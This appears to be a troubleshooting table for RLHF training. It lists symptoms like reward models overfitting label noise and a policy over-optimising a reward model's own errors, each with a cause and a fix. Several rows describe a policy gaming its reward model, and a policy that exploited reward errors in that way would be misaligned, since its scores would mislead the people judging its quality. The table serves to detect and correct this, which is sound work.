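| The reward model is much more accurate on its training comparisons than on reserved ones | It has fitted label noise | Train for fewer epochs or collect more labels |
| Both reward models score the policy higher on training prompts than on reserved ones | The policy has fitted its prompts | Add prompts or make fewer passes |
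| The first model's lead over the second is larger on reused prompts than on reserved ones | The policy has learned noise from reused labels | Use fresh prompts or cross-fit the reward model |
| The first model's score rises on all prompts while the second model's stalls or falls | Over-optimisation of the first model's own errors | Stop earlier and label the policy's current responses |
| Both models' scores rise but people see no improvement | Errors that both models share | Collect new human labels and change the base model; revise the labelling instructions if labellers share the error |
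| People like the responses to reserved prompts, but users are dissatisfied | The reserved prompts don't represent real use | Sample new prompts and whole conversations from current use |
| The chosen checkpoint scores lower on untouched prompts | Selection on the evaluation set | Report the untouched score |
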